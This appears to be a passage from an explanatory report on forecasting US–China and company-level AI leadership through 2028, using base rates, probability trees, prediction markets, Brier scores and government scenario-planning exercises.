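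The same scorecard lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Some of the misses came true later. The 2021 report predicted that Anthropic would become a third centre of AI research alongside OpenAI and DeepMind, and the 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war. Both forecasts covered only one year, but they describe the world of 2026 quite well. The 48% hit rate doesn't show whether the forecasters were good, because they gave no probabilities. Getting half right would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance, but poor if each had a 90% chance.

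### A worked forecast, starting from the base rate

The calculation below estimates the chance that a Chinese model has the highest ECI score of any released model on 31 December 2028, by any margin. The inputs are illustrative, chosen to show how to combine evidence, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

A base rate is how often an event of this kind has happened in comparable past periods. Epoch AI records that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. From January 2023 to November 2026 that makes 47 months without a Chinese lead. It would be rash to conclude that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the chance for the next month is:

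(0 + 1) / (47 + 2) = 1/49, or about 2%

If December passes without a Chinese lead, the chance for January falls to 1/50, and so on. The chance of no Chinese lead in any of the 25 months to the end of 2028 is therefore:

48/49 × 49/50 × … × 72/73 = 48/73, or 66%

That leaves a 34% chance of at least one Chinese lead, but the figure is sensitive to the assumptions. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that adds half a success and half a failure, gives about 19%. Starting the count in January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 made a Chinese lead plausible, gives 51%.

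The chance of leading on one particular day is much lower, because a Chinese model could take first place in 2027 and lose it within weeks. To lead on 31 December 2028, it must have moved ahead recently enough to still be there. The nine completed leads among American developers lasted 131 days on average, or 4.3 months. Seen from today, Laplace's rule gives every 4.3-month stretch the same chance of containing a Chinese breakthrough, including the last one before the deadline:

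4.3 / (47 + 4.3 + 1) = 8%

Anthropic's and Google's completed leads were shorter, at 41 days on average. With that figure, the chance is just under 3%.

### Splitting the forecast into cases

Base rates leave out what a forecaster knows about chips and policy. A probability tree includes that knowledge by splitting the future into cases and giving each a probability. This tree splits on whether American restrictions "bind" or "leak". They bind if Chinese companies' share of new AI compute, including chips they rent abroad, falls in 2027, and leak if it holds steady or rises.

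Suppose the restrictions have a 60% chance of binding. Chinese developers would then have to make up about 12 ECI points with a shrinking share of the world's chips, so the tree gives them a 4% chance of leading at the end of 2028. If the restrictions leak, they stay close enough for one very good release to put them ahead, and the chance is 15%. The total is:

0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 15% = 2.4% + 6% = 8.4%

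The restrictions are less likely to leak than to hold, but the leaking case accounts for more than two-thirds of the total probability. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study what would happen if the restrictions failed, even while expecting them to work.

### Updating on new evidence

New evidence should move the forecast according to how much more likely it is in one case than in the other. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 offers a test. Suppose the model has still not appeared by the end of March 2027, and that the forecaster considers this 60% likely if restrictions bind and 30% likely if they leak. The evidence is twice as likely in the first case, so it doubles the odds. They go from 60:40, or 1.5 to 1, to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The new total is:

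0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 15% = 6.75%, or about 6.8%

If GLM-5.5 appears by then, the chance that restrictions bind should fall to 46% and the total should rise to 9.9%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two possible totals average 8.4%, the same as the original forecast. Comparing the average with the original forecast is a useful check for bias, because the average would be lower if a forecaster reduced China's chances after a delay but didn't raise them after a punctual release.

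Most headlines justify only a small change to a forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, noted that on 23 October the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon on the Artificial Analysis index. Four days later the index changed its tests, which quadrupled Kimi's gap to the leader. A forecaster who had doubled the odds of a Chinese lead on 23 October would have had to reverse that change before the end of the month.

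### Varying the inputs

The next table repeats the calculation with different inputs. Each row gives a pair of chances that China leads, the first if restrictions bind and the second if they leak:

| Chance that China leads | Restrictions 50% likely to bind | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 8% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 4% or 15% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 8% or 30% | 19.0% | 13.5% | 10.2% |

Raising confidence in the restrictions from 50% to 90% roughly halves the estimate, while doubling the chances within the two cases doubles it. The forecast depends at least as much on what China could do in each case as on the constantly debated question of whether export controls work, and there is far less evidence about what China could do. The table gives an estimate of about 7%, but the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

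The tree also leaves out some routes to a Chinese lead, most importantly a deliberate American slowdown. If there were a 10% chance of a slowdown large enough to give China a 30% chance of leading, the total would rise from 6.8% to 9.1%. But the country question for 2028 counts a lead of less than 3 points as a tie, so the chance that it resolves to "China" is lower than the chance that a Chinese model has the top score.

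### Dividing the American share

With 6.8% for China and about 1% for the rest of the world, 92% remains for the United States. Dividing it among developers takes another judgement. The first column below shows how long each company held the top ECI score between March 2023 and September 2026. The second gives an illustrative chance that each leads at the end of 2028 if an American company does:

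| Developer | Share of time in first place | Chance if an American company leads | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16% | 36% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 80% | 34% | 31% |
| Google | 3% | 17% | 16% |
| xAI | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| Meta | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Another American company | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Based on past leadership alone, OpenAI would be the overwhelming favourite. The illustrative probabilities favour it less strongly because Anthropic has caught up and has recently improved faster. Google gets a higher probability than its record suggests because it designs its own chips, which will matter more if AI systems take over research. The lead also changes so often that being first today only slightly improves a company's chance of leading in 2028.

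These numbers hardly depend on the forecast for China. Even if China's chance were 19%, the highest figure in the table of inputs, Anthropic's would fall only from 33% to 29%. A company choosing among American suppliers can mostly ignore the argument about export controls.

### Why detailed stories mislead

Anthropic's account of a wide American lead is easy to believe because each step follows from the one before. Washington stops most smuggling, closes off rented chips abroad and curbs distillation. Chinese developers find no cheaper way to train, and American ones do not slow down. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only a third of the time:

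0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, even if it also makes it more vivid. The conditions here are not independent, since a government determined enough to stop smuggling would probably restrict rentals too, and this makes them more likely to hold together. But if the first condition had an 80% chance and each of the four others had a 90% chance once the earlier ones held, the whole story would have a 52% chance, far below the 80% a reader might remember.

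People who write a scenario may not believe all of it. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. The most likely single story can still be improbable, just as the most likely score in a football match usually doesn't happen.

Stories can also make an outcome look too unlikely. A critic could give each of five ways for China to take the lead a 2% chance and dismiss them one by one. If the five were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%.

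### Why this question is harder than most

The 47 months behind the base rate are closer to a single observation, one long American lead, than to 47 independent ones, because each month mostly repeats the one before. All nine changes of first place were between American companies, so they show how often the lead changes but not how a Chinese company would gain it.

Two pieces of evidence can also have the same cause. If GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model were both late, one chip shortage might have delayed both. In that case the second delay would add little, and the chance that restrictions bind would be closer to 75%, the result of doubling the odds once, than to 86%, the result of doubling them for each delay. Forecasters may also lack the strongest evidence about 2028, because laboratories have not released the models that would provide it.

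Governments and companies can change the outcome at short notice through decisions that trend lines don't allow for. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after announcing it in June 2026, and the model did not return until 1 July, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Under a rule that counts only models the public can use, OpenAI would have regained first place for most of June. In October, OpenAI stopped training its frontier models on the live internet because of the risks, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

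Some of these decisions respond to forecasts, so a good forecast can look wrong afterwards because people acted on it. If officials in Washington expect China to overtake the United States, they tighten the chip rules, which makes overtaking less likely. They may approve more chip sales if they expect a comfortable lead, which would shrink that lead.

Finally, most people with inside knowledge of the companies benefit if the gap looks larger or smaller than it is. Their statements are most useful when they go against those interests or include a number that someone can check later.

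### What traders and experts expect

In May 2026, Polymarket prices implied an 8% chance that a Chinese company would have the best model on Arena by 31 December, and a 2% chance by 30 June. The two prices are consistent, because a constant daily risk that adds up to 2% by the end of June would reach about 9% by the end of the year. Extending the 8% to 25 months at a constant daily risk gives a 24% chance of at least one Chinese lead, somewhat less than the 34% from Laplace's rule. These two estimates concern different leaderboards, so they should not match exactly.

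Such prices need careful reading, partly because nobody had traded the December contract in the previous 24 hours. Prices for unlikely events also tend to stay too high, because traders earn little by correcting them. A trader who thought China's true chance was 4% could have bet against it at 92 cents, and would have expected to make about 4 cents after tying up the money for more than seven months.

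Markets on individual companies can be even thinner. In late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed Google at 12%, OpenAI at 9%, xAI at 3% and DeepSeek at 2%. Total trading on the OpenAI contract was $194. The page also listed "Company B", a placeholder that nobody had traded, at 50%. A program that collected prices automatically might have treated it as the favourite.

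By mid-October, traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of that month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, 商傳媒 reported. Google's chance had been 12% less than three months earlier, and although that figure was for a different deadline, the size of the change suggests that market prices in 2026 are weak evidence about 2028. These markets also follow Arena's voters, whose rankings can differ from other measures. OpenAI was about to tie for first place on the ECI when traders gave it less than 1%.

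Traders and experts can disagree about the same contract. In August, Kalshi's contract on Anthropic leading LiveBench's coding tests at the end of December traded at close to 60%. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒. Traders seem to have given more weight to Anthropic's two-point lead at the time, while seven of the eight experts were thinking about an unreleased OpenAI model, a coding version of GPT-5.6. The panel also gave 9.5% to companies outside Kalshi's list. If one of them wins, all nine contracts pay nothing, so their prices should add up to less than 100%.

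Forecasting platforms offer more information about timing. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave artificial general intelligence a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Its timing affects leadership mainly through automated research. The forecast predates METR's findings at Anthropic, so its dates are probably too late.

Few experts give numbers. The best-known exception is the former Qwen leader, who in January 2026 put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at "20% or less". Spread evenly over that time, 20% becomes 9% to 14% for the 25 months to the end of 2028. This range is an upper limit, and it covers a lead over either company at any time, which is easier than leading the world on a given day.

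| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | A Chinese model leads the ECI at any time by the end of 2028 | 34% |
| Polymarket price of May 2026, extended | A Chinese model leads Arena at any time in 25 months | 24% |
| Head of Qwen, adjusted | Beating OpenAI or Anthropic at any time by the end of 2028 | At most 9% to 14% |
| Illustrative tree after the update | A Chinese model leads the ECI on 31 December 2028 | 6.8% |

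The estimates differ less than they appear to, because the first three give the chance of a lead at any time and the last gives the chance of a lead on a single day. None of them supports treating a Chinese lead as impossible or as the most likely outcome.

### Scoring a forecaster before 2028

A single result in 2028 will reveal little about who forecast well. If China does not lead, the forecaster who said 7% and the one who said 15% will both look sensible. The usual way to tell them apart is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

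score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. No Chinese model had reached first place on Arena's overall board by the end of June 2026, so a forecaster who agreed with the market's 2% scored 0.0004, and one who said 20% scored 0.04. If a Chinese model had come first, they would have scored 0.96 and 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

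The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score over many such questions is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging. The second part is luck, which the forecaster cannot change.

A forecaster can score well on easy questions without knowing anything about AI. Someone who had said every month since January 2023 that an American model had a 99% chance of leading the ECI would have an almost perfect score. It also takes many questions to compare forecasters on unlikely events. If the true chance is 7% each time, a forecaster who says 7% needs about 160 independent questions to reliably outscore one who says 15%.

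Nobody will answer 160 independent questions about AI leadership before 2028. The best substitute is a set of shorter-dated questions with uncertain answers that test the parts of the forecast separately:

| Question | Deadline | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Will Zhipu release GLM-5.5? | 31 March 2027 | Whether American restrictions are slowing Chinese developers |
| Will a Chinese model score 170 or more on the ECI? | 30 June 2027 | Moonshot's pace, which would take it there in late May |
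| Will the developer with the top ECI score on 1 April 2027 still have it? | 1 October 2027 | How long leads last |
| Will another leading developer delay a training run for safety, as Anthropic did? | 31 December 2027 | Whether pacing spreads |
| Will the American rule on overseas data centres still apply to Chinese companies? | 31 December 2027 | Whether the restrictions survive trade talks |

Forecasters should write down their probabilities and the exact resolution criteria before any of these events occur. They should also score a simple rule on the same questions, such as "every developer keeps last year's pace and every policy stays in place". If a forecaster has not beaten that rule by the end of 2027, there is little reason to prefer their 2028 probabilities to the rule's.

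## How governments and AI companies plan with scenarios

In scenario planning, planners write several different futures and test each option in all of them. Officials deciding whether to build a data centre need more than an estimate that China has a 7% chance of leading in 2028. They also need to know how each choice would turn out if China did lead, or if American companies pulled far ahead and stopped selling their best models abroad, and scenario planning can help them work this out.

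### The procedure

1. Fix the decision. "What should we do about AI?" is too broad, but planners can compare answers to "Where should our ministries get their AI until 2030?"
2. List the driving forces, such as chip supply, US export rules and the quality of open-weight models.
3. Choose the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. A force that matters but is predictable, such as the number of pensioners in 2030, stays the same in every scenario.
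4. Write three to five futures that combine these forces differently, and check each for contradictions.
5. Test every option in every future. Planners call an option robust if it does tolerably well in all of them.
6. Name the signs that would show which future is arriving, and agree in advance what to do when they appear.

Published AI scenarios often stop at the fourth step and leave the rest to their readers.

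The French government, RAND and the US military began planning with scenarios in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The oil company Shell brought the method into business around 1970, and other companies took notice when Shell handled the 1973 oil crisis successfully. By 1981, 38% of the large American companies in the Fortune 1000 reported using it, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

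### Britain's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how British officials carried out the first four steps. In 2023 they consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, including AI capability, safety and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible futures. The officials removed combinations that were implausible or contradictory, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

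The June 2026 update added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and replaced most of the text:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | International picture |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | The US keeps a narrow lead over China |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Many countries compete at the frontier; Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe |
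| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most mental tasks | Profits flow abroad and Britain depends more on the US |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | The US controls access to the best systems, with China close behind |

China does not have the best models in any of these summaries, though in the Slow Burn scenario it might overtake the United States by 2040. A department planning for a Chinese lead in 2028 would have to write a sixth scenario.

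The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government used the first set of scenarios to test their policies. That shows demand for them, but not that any policy improved. They also took about two years to reach the public, from 2023 to April 2025, and AI had changed a great deal by then.

The new set's two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are already partly out of date. In both, AI systems in 2030 still struggle to produce novel insights. Three months after publication, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Answers in mathematics are easier to check than those in most research, but planners who use these scenarios should now revise that assumption.

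### Other countries' scenarios

In February 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four trajectories ranging from a stall in AI progress to an acceleration. This work contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a notice beside the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The scenarios are mainly about how fast AI improves, but forecasting who will lead requires knowing how far apart the developers are.

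Canada's government made that distance one of its three main variables. On 26 March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and a think tank brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the group discussed. In "Hypercompetition", two or more developers control superintelligent systems, and the main danger is a sudden AI-driven war. In "Hyperpower", only one developer does, and the danger is global tyranny. A Canadian official who took both scenarios seriously would not simply want the widest possible American lead.

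RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures for the balance of power. A RAND newsletter about the study, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), gives some of their titles, including "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s". Eight futures cover more possibilities than two, but few officials have time to test a policy in all of them.

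### Playing out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers responding to an invented crisis. RAND runs a series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". By late 2025 it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That is about 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six of these sessions. The players, acting as advisers to the US president, learn that the Chinese Communist Party has launched a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have achieved it already and asks for government support.

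The players' advice depended on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise could not settle this disagreement, because no game can show how long a real lead would last. It also began with China deciding to race, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and others doubt that the Chinese government has made that decision.

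In another game, Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it a more rigid structure the following year. Players can learn from it how a race might escalate, but it cannot show that real governments would start one, because every player begins with the goal of developing such AI.

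For the story in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to work out how governments and companies might react to each advance. The exercises probably made these reactions more believable, but that does not make the events that prompt them more likely.

### Government exercises

The White House was planning for an AI contest with China before ChatGPT came out. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had government departments work through how an AI arms race might go, from trade wars to military conflict, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. The United States introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips that October, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the exercise led to them.

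On 27 April 2026 the US Army invited 14 executives from technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, to the Pentagon to discuss cyber defence in an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis. The army wanted advice on where to invest in automated defences (Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026)). Many of these companies sell such defences. The army also assumed part of the answer, since the exercise's stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI agents (U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026)).

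Breaking Defense reports that the day was a seminar in which each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions, and that it produced no definitive answers.

In July the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game with members of two House committees, set during a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. A bipartisan group played the US government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government, and kept moving its attacks to whatever the Americans had left exposed. An opponent that adapts is more useful than a fixed script, though an agent trained on past operations may miss a new kind of attack. CSIS's *Red Kraken* then advised Congress to pay for more games with AI opponents and to work with think tanks like CSIS, so CSIS has an interest in the advice. Reporting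 on the game, Defense One (2026) quoted a speaker who said "we know China is three to five months behind us". Published estimates vary more widely, so planners should repeat such games, once with China one month behind and once with it nine months behind.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies send people to other organisations' exercises and publish scenarios to influence governments, as Anthropic did with its essay on 2028. They have disclosed little about whether scenarios guide their own decisions on chips, training runs or releases. Shell, by contrast, has published long accounts of the futures it plans for.

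The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, such as Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, are the closest thing to public planning and resemble the sixth step of the procedure. A threshold is useful only if somebody can measure whether it has been crossed. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied so much with the assumptions that the company could have been far below the threshold or well past it.

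### A worked example: where should an ally get its AI?

Suppose that a mid-sized American ally must decide where its public services will get their AI until 2030. It can buy services from American companies, build its own data centres, or run open-weight models on rented machines. The table gives each option an illustrative score out of 100 in three of the British scenarios:

| Option | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
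|---|---|---|---|
| Buy American services | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Build data centres | 70 | 60 | 35 |
| Rely on open-weight models | 80 | 40 | 10 |

In Open Frontier, free models are nearly as good as the American ones, so buying American models wastes money. Computing power is scarce, so the country benefits from having its own. In Transformation Economy, American models can do most office work, and a country without them falls behind. In Take-Off, the best systems are far ahead of everything else, and the United States decides who may use them. No option scores very well in Take-Off, because the systems are dangerous even to their owners.

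Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If the country buys American services and Open Frontier arrives, its regret is 80 − 50 = 30:

| Option | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy American services | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Build data centres | 10 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Rely on open-weight models | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

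Building has the lowest maximum regret, although it is not the best option in any scenario. A cautious government with no idea of the odds might therefore choose it.

The choice still depends on how likely each scenario is. Building scores 20 points more than buying in Open Frontier but 20 or 25 points less in the other two scenarios. So building has the higher expected score only if the probability of Open Frontier is above 50% to 56%, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two. A government that thought all three equally likely should buy, because buying would average 63 points and building 55.

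The result is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If building scored 25 in Take-Off instead of 35, its maximum regret would rise to 35, and buying would have the lowest maximum regret. Nobody can estimate such a score to within ten points. The table is most useful for showing officials which number to argue about, in this case how much a country's own data centres would be worth if it could not get the best models.

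The government can also combine options. If it split its budget equally between buying and building, and the scores averaged, it would score 60, 70 and 47.5. Its maximum regret would fall to 20, lower than for any single option. In practice, half a data centre may cost more than half the price of a whole one, but the government could secure a site and a grid connection now and decide on the chips later. Chermack and colleagues describe a method by Han Smit and Thras Moraitis for valuing this kind of waiting, including an example of an airport that expands in stages.

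Two signs could trigger the purchase of chips. One is an open-weight model scoring within 3 ECI points of the best closed model, a gap that averaged 8 points in 2026. The other is a new interruption of American supply, like the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which would have left a ministry relying on it looking for a replacement.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science deliberately gave its scenarios no likelihoods. It argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so calculating probabilities does not help. Likelihoods could also cause a practical problem, because officials who see that one future has a 60% chance may stop reading about the others.

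Forecasters reply that every decision implies odds anyway. An ally that buys American services is acting as if the Open Frontier scenario were unlikely, even if no one has written down a probability. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, described policy as making complicated bets and asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds", according to Lawfare.

The best evidence for using numerical probabilities comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017). Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarse categories that phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely" convey. Rounding made the forecasts consistently less accurate, so the exact numbers had contained information. But questions in forecasting tournaments have deadlines and clear answers, so the finding may not apply to a question as broad as "Will the future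 look like Take-Off?"

Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for research on superforecasters, think scenario planners and forecasters need each other. In an interview for Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic faulted modellers who believe they can know the future if they model it carefully enough, and planners who treat it as completely open. In their article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), he and Tetlock proposed combining the two methods. Planners write the scenarios and identify what should happen early on if the world is heading towards each one. They turn these early signs into precise questions, and forecasters estimate a probability for each question and keep updating it.

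For Open Frontier, one such question could be "Will an open-weight model be within 3 ECI points of the best closed model on 30 June 2027?" If forecasters raised their estimate from 10% to 40%, the ally would have reason to build its data centre sooner. The question is useful because its answer differs between scenarios, unlike the answer to "Will AI improve in 2027?", which is yes in all of them.

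This approach also works when scenarios overlap, as the five British ones do. The future could combine Open Frontier's cheap models with Transformation Economy's job losses, so the five scenarios' probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Forecasters can still estimate the probability of each event separately.

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned the proposal into a procedure. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, break each scenario into drivers and then into observable signals. They keep the questions whose answers would most inform decision-makers, and revisit the scenarios when an answer contradicts an assumption. The method needs a steady supply of forecasters, though, and the RAND programme behind it has closed. RAND says the programme attracted 3,433 forecasters, who made about 200,000 forecasts on 409 questions.

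### How scenarios mislead

A paper that contrasts one good future with one bad one usually leads readers to favor the policy that separates them. Anthropic's essay on 2028 has this form, and a reader who accepts both scenarios is most of the way to accepting tighter chip controls. Adding a scenario in which the recommended policy fails would correct this. In that scenario, Washington would tighten the controls, but China would still be five months behind and Huawei would gain the customers that Nvidia lost.

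Readers can also mistake a vivid story for a forecast. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, their median dates for artificial general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2035. They first explained this in a footnote, which probably shaped readers' impressions less than the year in the title did. They later moved the explanation to the foreword. In January 2026, nine months after publication, the AI Futures Project was still "correcting common misunderstandings" about its dates.

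Planners can become too attached to one scenario. Perry World House's *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* warns that the Pentagon's focus on a war over Taiwan could skew what it buys and cause it to overlook other threats. The army and CSIS games of 2026 were both set in Indo-Pacific crises. Neither would have shown officials what to do if an American company pulled far ahead of all other companies and the US government.

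Many scenario exercises don't change decisions. Australia requires large companies to test their plans against climate scenarios, but a study of 24 of them, summarised by Chermack and colleagues, found that many treated the exercise as "box-ticking" and few could point to a changed investment or business model. A review of 52 studies for the European Environment Agency found that even good scenarios fail to affect policy when they are irrelevant to the decision or lack support inside the organisation.

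In 2005 a planning team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three scenarios for the centre's future that took commercial and foreign spaceflight seriously. The centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own, which assumed that the centre would stay dominant. The discussions still had some effect, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry and adopted some of the team's ideas. Officials in a country that has led AI since 2023 could easily make the same mistake of assuming that their lead will last.

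### Does it improve decisions?

Most of the evidence that scenario planning works is poor. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that the literature mostly asserts that it works and rarely tests it. Many studies are success stories told by the consultants who ran the exercise. One study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful companies may be more likely to plan this way.

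Phadnis and colleagues ran three of the better tests, using real decisions about American transport. Experts judged possible investments, such as ports and rail lines, before and after a one-day workshop with several scenarios. At one port, 70% of their judgements changed, yet their average confidence stayed at 81%. The workshop therefore did not reduce overconfidence, even though supporters say that doing so is one of the main benefits of scenarios.

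The experts did become more flexible. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. This matters for the ally's decision, because keeping the option to build later has clear value. But flexibility is not always better, and the researchers could not check whether the new choices turned out well. The tests also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from a day of discussion with other experts.

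In the port experiment, experts who changed their minds after studying a single scenario tended to favour investments that were useful in that scenario. Of the changed judgements about such investments, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. An official who reads only *AI 2027*, or only Anthropic's essay, may shift in the same way.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) came closer to measuring success in a laboratory study. Participants played a business game that they could win only by abandoning their old strategy. Those who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. Imagining these futures helped less when the old strategy had worked very well, as it had for NASA's leaders.

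Governments could produce better evidence on whether scenarios improve decisions at little cost. Before an exercise, they could ask every official to choose an option in writing, then give half of them the scenarios and the other half an ordinary briefing, and ask both groups again. They could judge a 2027 choice between American services and open-weight models by the end of 2028, whereas a port investment takes 30 years to judge.
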